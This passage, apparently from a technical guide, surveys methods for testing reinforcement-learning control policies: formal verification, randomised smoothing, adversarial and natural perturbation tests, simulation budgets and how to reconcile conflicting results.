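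The competition has similar cases. CORA returned "unknown" for one double-pendulum policy, but CROWN-Reach proved the policy safe in 67 seconds after splitting the set of starting states into 225 pieces. JuliaReach also proved it safe, in 14 minutes.

No tool proved that the docking policy keeps to its speed limit for 40 seconds from every permitted start, although simulated runs looked safe. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the limit changing with the distance between the two spacecraft. The fastest starts are also already at 98% of the limit, so even a slight overestimate of the speed can make the proof fail. JuliaReach completed the proof for a range of starting velocities half as wide.

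A policy may also be safe in much of the region that the proof doesn't cover. For the eight-variable quadrotor, Yang and colleagues certified less than a thousandth of 1% of the box, but in simulation their policy worked from most of it. "Falsified" is a much stronger result than "unknown" when the tool supplies a failing run that the tester can replay.

### When the model or the code is wrong

A proof gives no guarantee about the real system if its equations don't match that system. With a step factor of 0.25, the two-attractor policy provably stays between 0.5 and 1.5. That proof remains correct for 0.25, but if the real motor responds more strongly and the factor is 0.9, the policy overshoots from a start at 1.5 and fails, as in the earlier sweep.

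A tester can allow for some uncertainty by proving the claim for a range of models. In this case, the state stays between 0.5 and 1.5 for every step factor from 0 to 0.53. The verifier can treat the factor as another input, which adds one more dimension to split. The proof protects only against errors that the tester thought to include.

Even a small change in the model can reverse the result. In the competition's single-pendulum task, the policy updates its command every 0.05 seconds, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that it meets the requirement. A fourth tool, immrax, models the policy as updating continuously. In that model, a simulated run from one corner of the starting set enters the safe range too late, so the policy fails.

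Errors in the verification code are just as damaging. Yang and colleagues found that an earlier program for a six-variable aircraft model skipped any state where at least one value was within 0.1 of zero, though it was meant to skip only states where all six were. In a box from −1 to 1, this left about 47% of the volume unchecked. After the program's developers fixed the error, their training method no longer produced a policy that passed. Li and colleagues (2025) also report that in two earlier methods, the policy's action at the goal would have moved the system away from it, so the proofs of convergence were invalid.

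### A statistical guarantee without equations

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against altered observations using only rollouts. The tester adds random noise to every observation before the policy receives it. The same noise must be added when the policy is deployed, because the guarantee applies only to the policy with noise.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the adversary a budget B for the whole episode. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the sizes of its changes at each step, then √(e₁² + e₂² + …) can't exceed B. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the policy passes with probability p when there is no attack. Under any attack within the budget, it passes with probability at least

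Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The guarantee is possible because the noise makes observations with and without an attack hard to tell apart. Kumar and colleagues proved that, even for an adversary that adapts as the episode unfolds, the worst case is no worse than spending the whole budget on one number in the first observation. The formula then comes from comparing two bell curves whose centres are B apart.

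The tester estimates p from repeated runs. If 1,000 runs produce no failures, p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence. The guaranteed pass rate under attack is then 96% for B = σ, 77% for B = 2σ and 40% for B = 3σ. To bound the total reward, the tester can count a run as a pass if its total reward exceeds some threshold. On Pong and cart-pole, the guaranteed average reward of smoothed policies was higher than the reward that unprotected policies earned under attack.

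Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, also certify single actions, for policies that choose the action with the highest estimated value. They average each value over the noise and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. If the best action then has value q₁ and the next best q₂, the choice can't change while the observation error is smaller than

(σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

With σ = 0.1 and values of 0.7 and 0.5, this limit is 0.026. More noise makes the values change less with the observation, but it also tends to bring q₁ and q₂ closer together. Certifying actions alone gives no guarantee on total reward if even one action in the episode might change. Wu and colleagues therefore also calculate lower bounds on the reward that allow for changed actions.

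Smoothing works poorly against errors that persist throughout an episode. In the two-attractor example, an error of 0.1 at each of 100 steps uses a budget of 1, and with σ = 0.1 the guaranteed pass rate is then practically zero. Raising σ to 1 ruins the policy, because the noise changes its average action from s − s³ to −2s − s³, which pushes every state towards zero instead of the goal. A proof from the equations gives a much stronger guarantee here. If the state starts between 0.5 and 1.5, errors of up to 0.1 at every step, in any pattern, can never push it out of that range.

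## Choosing methods within a budget and reconciling their results

A proof covers more cases than anyone could run one by one, but it needs equations that few testers have. Most other methods run the policy in its environment, so testers commonly measure how much simulation they need by counting environment steps. In each step, the policy takes one action and then the simulator updates once.

### Costs in environment steps

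The cost of a method that runs the policy is the number of runs multiplied by their length. To show that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs 2,995 runs without a failure. If each lasts 1,000 steps, the total is

2,995 × 1,000 ≈ 3 million steps

A fast simulator can do this in minutes. A real robot that takes 20 commands a second would need about 42 hours.

Young and Pugeault used 380,000 steps to calculate the full set of Lyapunov exponents for their walker (20 starts × 1,000 steps × 19 parallel runs). The same number of steps would cover 380 ordinary 1,000-step runs. If none of those runs failed, the failure rate would be below about 0.8% with 95% confidence.

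Nasir and Zenati give the computation needed for a map of finite-time exponents as the number of grid points times the steps per run. With 100 points per state variable and 20 steps per run, two variables take 100² × 20 = 200,000 steps and four take 100⁴ × 20 = 2 billion.

A grid is efficient in one dimension. For the two-attractor example, 100 evenly spaced starts with 20 steps each take 2,000 steps and locate the boundary to within about 0.02, or one percentage point of failure probability. The same 2,000 steps would allow 20 random rollouts of 100 steps, and if five of them failed, the interval for the failure probability would be 8.7% to 49.1%. The grid is this precise because the failure region has a single edge, and it could miss a failing strip narrower than its spacing. A tester who makes such a map should also apply the failure criterion to the final states. This takes no extra simulation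 and identifies which side of the boundary fails, which can't be determined from the exponents.

Trained adversaries require much more computation. Gleave and colleagues trained each opponent for 20 million steps. Young and Pugeault trained their policies for 1 to 5 million steps. An adversary that alters observations learns by similar algorithms, so a few million steps is a reasonable guess for training one. If each took a million steps, the 2,328 attackers that Andam and colleagues ran against each policy would take 2.3 billion steps in total.

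Proofs use computing time instead of environment steps. In the examples above, they took from under two seconds for a pendulum to 58 hours for a six-variable quadrotor. Learning a Lyapunov function can take hours even without a proof. Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar (2026), in *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers*, estimated regions of attraction for policies that control orientation and position. Training or refitting the function for a faulty actuator took 2.5 to 6.7 hours per case, about eight times as long as estimating the region by simulation. They formally verified the result only for rotation in a plane.

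The table assumes runs of 1,000 steps where the length isn't fixed by the example:

| Method | Question it answers | Access needed | Example cost in steps | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random runs | How often does the policy fail? | Starts drawn from the stated distribution | 3 million for "below 1 in 1,000" | Very rare failures |
| Sweep of one condition | At what level do failures begin? | Simulator settings | 6 million for six levels with 1,000 starts each | Combinations of conditions |
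| Directed search | Does a failure exist? | Choice of each start | 31,000 to the first failure on Cart Pole | Failure rate |
| Importance sampling | How likely is a rare failure? | Choice of starts and their probabilities | 15 million for a humanoid | Regions the sampler never reaches |
| Gradient attack | Can small sensor errors cause failure? | Network weights | 600,000 for 600 runs | Errors that do harm only in sequence |
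| Trained adversary | How badly can an opponent or faulty sensor hurt the policy? | Unlimited runs against the policy | 20 million for one opponent | Weaknesses its training doesn't find |
| Lyapunov exponents | How fast do nearby runs separate? | Control of every state variable | 380,000 for a walker | Whether the runs fail |
| Finite-time exponent map | Where do nearby starts separate? | Control of every state variable | 200,000 for two variables, 2 billion for four | Which side fails |
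| Morse graph | Where do runs end up? | Control of every state variable | 6.6 million for a pendulum | Regions smaller than a cell |
| Proof | Can the policy fail within stated limits? | Equations and network weights | None, but seconds to days of computing | Errors in the equations or code |

The choice of method often depends on the tester's access to the system before budget becomes a factor. Someone testing a finished product on a real machine can usually set only a few starting conditions, which rules out most of the methods in the lower half of the table.

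### Proofs and attacks on the same policies

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, used 780 policies to compare a proof tool with an attack. The policies steer a small wheeled robot using seven distance sensors and the direction and distance of the target. Each had succeeded in at least 96% of its training runs.

Amir and colleagues checked three rules for each policy. The robot must not drive forward when an obstacle is too close straight ahead, to the front left or to the front right, if it could turn away instead. The verifier covered every permitted combination of sensor readings, while the gradient attack searched for a single combination that broke the rule. Each algorithm produced 260 policies, so there were 780 checks per row:

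| Training algorithm | Violations the attack found | Violations the verifier found |
|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 405 | 765 |
| Reinforce | 671 | 761 |
| PPO | 345 | 600 |

The attack missed a third of the violations. It missed more of them in DDQN's policies than in Reinforce's, which made DDQN look much safer, although the verifier found almost no difference between the two. Part of the gap between the attack and the verifier probably arose because the attack was weak. It started only from the middle of the permitted readings and took 40 steps of 0.01, so it couldn't move any reading by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Starting from several random points would probably have found more violations.

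The verifier found violations in 91% of the checks, although all the policies had success rates of at least 96%. Both results can be right because one bad combination of readings is enough for a violation, and the robot may seldom or never meet that combination in an ordinary arena. The success rate is the better guide to everyday performance, but each violation is a specific fault the developer can fix. Amir and colleagues also ran policies on a physical robot and confirmed that the ones the verifier had flagged misbehaved.

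The verifier also found endless loops, such as a robot turning right, then left, then right again without ever moving forward. Such a loop is a spurious attractor made up of several states. In one example, adding an obstacle 30 degrees to the robot's left broke the loop and the robot reached its target, so a test in a slightly different arena would have missed the loop. Amir and colleagues left loops out of the comparison because gradient attacks are poorly suited to violations that take several steps.

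*Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) found a similar gap when it used gradient attacks and a verifier separately to screen out bad policies. In several cases, screening with gradient attacks kept unsuccessful policies that the verifier removed.

### Stability measures and simulated failures

Few studies apply a dynamical method and a stress test to the same policies. In Young and Pugeault's experiments, a lower exponent did not reliably predict better performance under sensor noise. They also calculated an exponent for the reward, which measures how quickly the rewards of two nearby runs separate. It was positive on the walking and running tasks but negative on the three simplest tasks, even for the Dreamer V3 policies whose states separated chaotically. A tester who finds a positive state exponent can calculate the reward exponent from the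 same runs to see whether the chaos affects the score.

Tariq and colleagues compared learned Lyapunov functions with simulation on 39 policies. They started with 48 but excluded nine because the goal was not stable in a local test. Six of those nine settled near the goal without reaching it, so they might have passed under a failure criterion that accepted any nearby state.

They then simulated faulty actuators, for example by rotating each command by up to 40 degrees, and checked whether the region calculated for the fault-free machine still met the Lyapunov conditions. In 21 of the 32 cases with rotated commands, the region no longer met them, yet every sampled start in those regions still reached the goal. As with the unproved policies above, not meeting the conditions doesn't show that the policy fails in that region.

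Different Lyapunov functions also produced very different results for the same policy. Across 55 cases with faulty actuators, the new method recovered a median of 99.9% of the region estimated by simulation, an ordinary neural Lyapunov function 73.0%, and two standard formulas about 59% each. Every sampled start in the tested range reached the goal, so the small regions were due to the functions rather than the policies. Tariq and colleagues chose these 55 cases because the standard formulas did badly on them. On 31 of the 39 policies with healthy actuators, the new method and both formulas covered the whole range.

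Sampling, too, missed a second balance point inside the tested range of one policy for rotation in a plane, where all the sampled starts converged to the goal. Tariq and colleagues show that a continuous policy for this task must have a second balance point somewhere if the goal is stable. The policy turns in opposite directions on either side of the goal, so its direction must change again somewhere else on the circle. Random starts almost never land exactly on such a point, just as they almost never land on zero in the two-attractor example.

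Neither study trained an adversary against its policies, so neither shows whether the policies with the highest exponents, or the smallest certified regions, are also the easiest to attack.

### Natural changes and optimised attacks

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari policies with an optimised attack and with six simple changes to the screen: brightness and contrast, blur, a small rotation, a shift of one or two pixels, a slight change of perspective, and compression artefacts. The attack searched for the smallest change that would alter the policy's action. The simple changes needed no access to the policy. Korkmaz measured the damage as

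(normal score − score with the change) / (normal score − lowest score)

so that 0 means no loss and 1 means total collapse.

In 24 of the 30 combinations of game and simple change, the simple change did more damage than the attack. Many of the differences were tiny, because both reduced the score almost to its minimum. The gap was largest in JamesBond, where the attack caused damage of 0.45 and the simple changes caused between 0.64 and 0.91. In 27 of the 30 combinations, the simple change also altered the picture less than the attack did, according to a measure designed to match human perception.

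The results show that a tester who runs only attacks with a small limit per pixel can miss ordinary changes that ruin a policy. A blurred screen isn't necessarily the worst case, though. The attack changes one action at a time and doesn't plan ahead, so a trained adversary might have done more damage. Korkmaz also set the strength of each simple change separately for each game.

Korkmaz then tested policies trained with SA-DDQN and RADIAL, two methods for making policies resist small pixel errors. At the strengths used before, nearly every change ruined both these policies and the ordinary ones. Blur on BankHeist was an exception for the SA-DDQN policy, causing damage of 0.003, compared with 0.985 for the RADIAL policy and 0.983 for the ordinary one.

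The evidence against robust training comes from milder changes. When Korkmaz varied the brightness, adding between 3.1 and 20 to each pixel's value made a policy trained for robustness fail almost completely but barely affected the ordinary policy. This difference didn't appear in the full-strength tests because nearly all the policies had already failed. Korkmaz concludes that ordinary training gives more robust policies across a wide range of natural changes. The blur result is an exception, so a tester should vary the strength of each change separately.

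Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the parts of the screen to which a policy is most sensitive. For each screen in a set of runs, the method calculates the gradient g, the pattern of pixel changes that most quickly weakens the policy's preference for its current action. It averages ggᵀ over all the screens to get a matrix L, whose leading eigenvector G is the pattern that best represents the gradients. If a second set of runs gives the pattern G′, the overlap with the first set is

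(G′ᵀLG′) / (GᵀLG)

An overlap of 1 means that the second pattern captures the original sensitivities as well as the first did, and 0 means that it captures none of them. These are the overlaps with normal play for ordinary policies:

| Game | Normal play again | Optimised attack | Brightness and contrast | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| BankHeist | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
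| RoadRunner | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Pong | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The first column matters because two normal runs of Pong already differ a good deal. The drop from that baseline suggests that attacks and natural changes bring out sensitivities that normal play doesn't. But some of the drop may simply occur because a policy that plays badly reaches different screens, and because rotating a screen moves every object to different pixels even if the policy is sensitive to the same object. The overlaps compare each change only with normal play, so they don't measure how much the attack and the blur have in common.

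Policies trained with SA-DDQN still had sensitive areas, but these formed separate patches and were in different places from those of ordinary policies. On RoadRunner and Freeway, the SA-DDQN policies' sensitivity also varied much more from moment to moment. Robust training may therefore move a weakness instead of removing it, so rerunning the attack that exposed the old weakness would be a poor check. An average over the whole episode could also hide a few very sensitive moments.

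### Whether rankings carry over between tasks

*RoAd-RL* ran the same attacks and defences on six trained agents, three for landing a spacecraft and three for driving on a highway. Each combination had 600 episodes, spread over five error sizes from 0 to 0.05. The table gives the average score as a fraction of the score with no attack, for two agents per task:

| Task and agent | One-step attack | Ten-step attack | Attack on two readings | Ten-step attack with smoothing |
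|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 | 0.871 |
| Lunar Lander, SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 | 0.752 |
| Highway, DQN | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 | 0.993 |
| Highway, SAC | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.003 | 0.530 |

The one-step attack was the strongest against DQN on Lunar Lander but the weakest against SAC on the same task. A tester who had picked one attack from results on the other agent would have underestimated the damage. The comparison between algorithms is not quite fair, because the error size limits the error in each reading separately for DQN but limits the length of the whole error vector for SAC, which is a tighter restriction. With Highway's 25 readings, the DQN attacker could use a total error five times as long.

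The ranking of defences also changed between environments. Smoothing, which averages the last three observations, recovered some of SAC's lost score on Lunar Lander, but it nearly halved SAC's score on Highway, where the attacks did no harm. *RoAd-RL* describes smoothing as consistently strong, but its own results support that only for some agents. Clipping unusual readings was the best defence for DQN on Highway against the one-step attack, with a score of 0.983, but it reduced DQN's score on Lunar Lander to −0.453.

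The two PPO agents show how a poor policy can look robust. On Lunar Lander, attacks raised PPO's average score by 28% to 47% because the agent was so weak that random disturbances sometimes helped. On Highway, PPO scored 1.000 under every attack and defence, possibly because it chose the same actions whatever it observed. *RoAd-RL* tested only one trained agent for each task and algorithm, so any of these patterns might change with another training run.

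### When two results conflict

Suppose that four reports on the two-attractor policy give failure probabilities of 0%, 25%, 30% and 35%. All four can be correct. The first uses starts between 0.5 and 1.5, and the others use starts between −0.5 and 1.5. The third also allows sensor errors of up to 0.1, and the fourth allows an opponent to push the state by up to 0.05 at each step. Before looking for a deeper explanation, a tester should compare four things:

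1. **The failure criterion.** Apply one criterion to the recorded runs from both tests. A low reward, a broken Lyapunov condition and a crash are different events.
2. **The starts.** Compare the ranges and the distributions, and check whether either test left out unsolvable cases.
3. **The perturbation set.** Compare the size of the errors, how the test measures that size, and whether errors can change at every step.
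4. **The search effort.** Compare the number of runs, the training given to any adversary, and the points from which each search began.

If the first three match, a confirmed failure outweighs any number of unsuccessful searches. In the two-attractor example with sensor errors of up to 0.1, the attack that changes the action most gives a failure probability of 25%, while a planned attack gives 30%. The 30% figure is right, because anyone can replay the failures that the planned attack found.

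Total failure rates can also hide disagreement, because opposite changes in individual cases can cancel out, as they did for Sawada and Kasahara. Running both tests on the same starts makes it possible to compare their results case by case.

The next step is to replay each method's failures under the conditions of the others. This requires recording the starting state, the random key and every perturbation. In the two-attractor example, the policy fails from 0.05 under the adversary or a constant sensor offset, but almost never with random errors. The remedy is to calibrate the sensor or make the policy tolerate an offset. The policy also fails from −0.3 with no errors, so better sensors wouldn't help there.

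If testing finds a failure inside a region that a proof covers, the simulator doesn't match the equations, the code has an error, or the test and the proof define failure differently.

### An order of work

Tests that need few steps should come first, because a single serious failure may be enough to send the policy back for more training. With a budget of a million steps, or 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps, a reasonable plan is:

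1. Write down the failure criterion, the starts and the perturbation limits, and check the criterion by watching a few runs.
2. Make 300 random runs from the stated distribution. If none fails, the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence.
3. Make 100 runs from starts that look hardest, spread evenly over those areas.
4. Spend 300 runs on realistic changes, such as four conditions at three levels with the same 25 starts each. With so few starts, this reliably finds only failure rates above about 11% at any one level. Include a constant sensor offset in each direction.
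5. Use 100 runs for a gradient attack if the network's weights are available, or for larger changes if they aren't.
6. Keep the last 200 runs for replaying failures and testing nearby starts.

With 100 million steps, the tester can begin with the same plan and then go further if the policy survives:

1. Run two different directed searches with 2,500 tests each, which takes 5 million steps. At least one should not depend on the reward.
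2. Map a few two-dimensional slices around the failures and near-failures. At 200,000 steps each, five slices take a million.
3. Train three adversaries with different methods or starting weights, at about 20 million steps each. Try the same procedure on a policy with a known weakness, within this allowance, to check that it works.
4. Spend about 15 million steps on importance sampling if failures are too rare to count directly, and include some plain runs to catch regions the sampler misses.
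5. Fix the final policy, then make 3,000 fresh random runs. This takes 3 million steps, and if none fails it puts the failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

This leaves about 15 million steps for replays and repeats. If the equations are available, work on a proof can proceed at the same time, starting with a small region around the goal. For a system with only two or three state variables, starting with the map and the proof makes more sense, because doing so may answer most of the questions with less compute than training one adversary.

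Retraining to remove a failure produces a new policy, which may fail in new places. The old failures are a useful first check on it, but the random runs have to be repeated in full.
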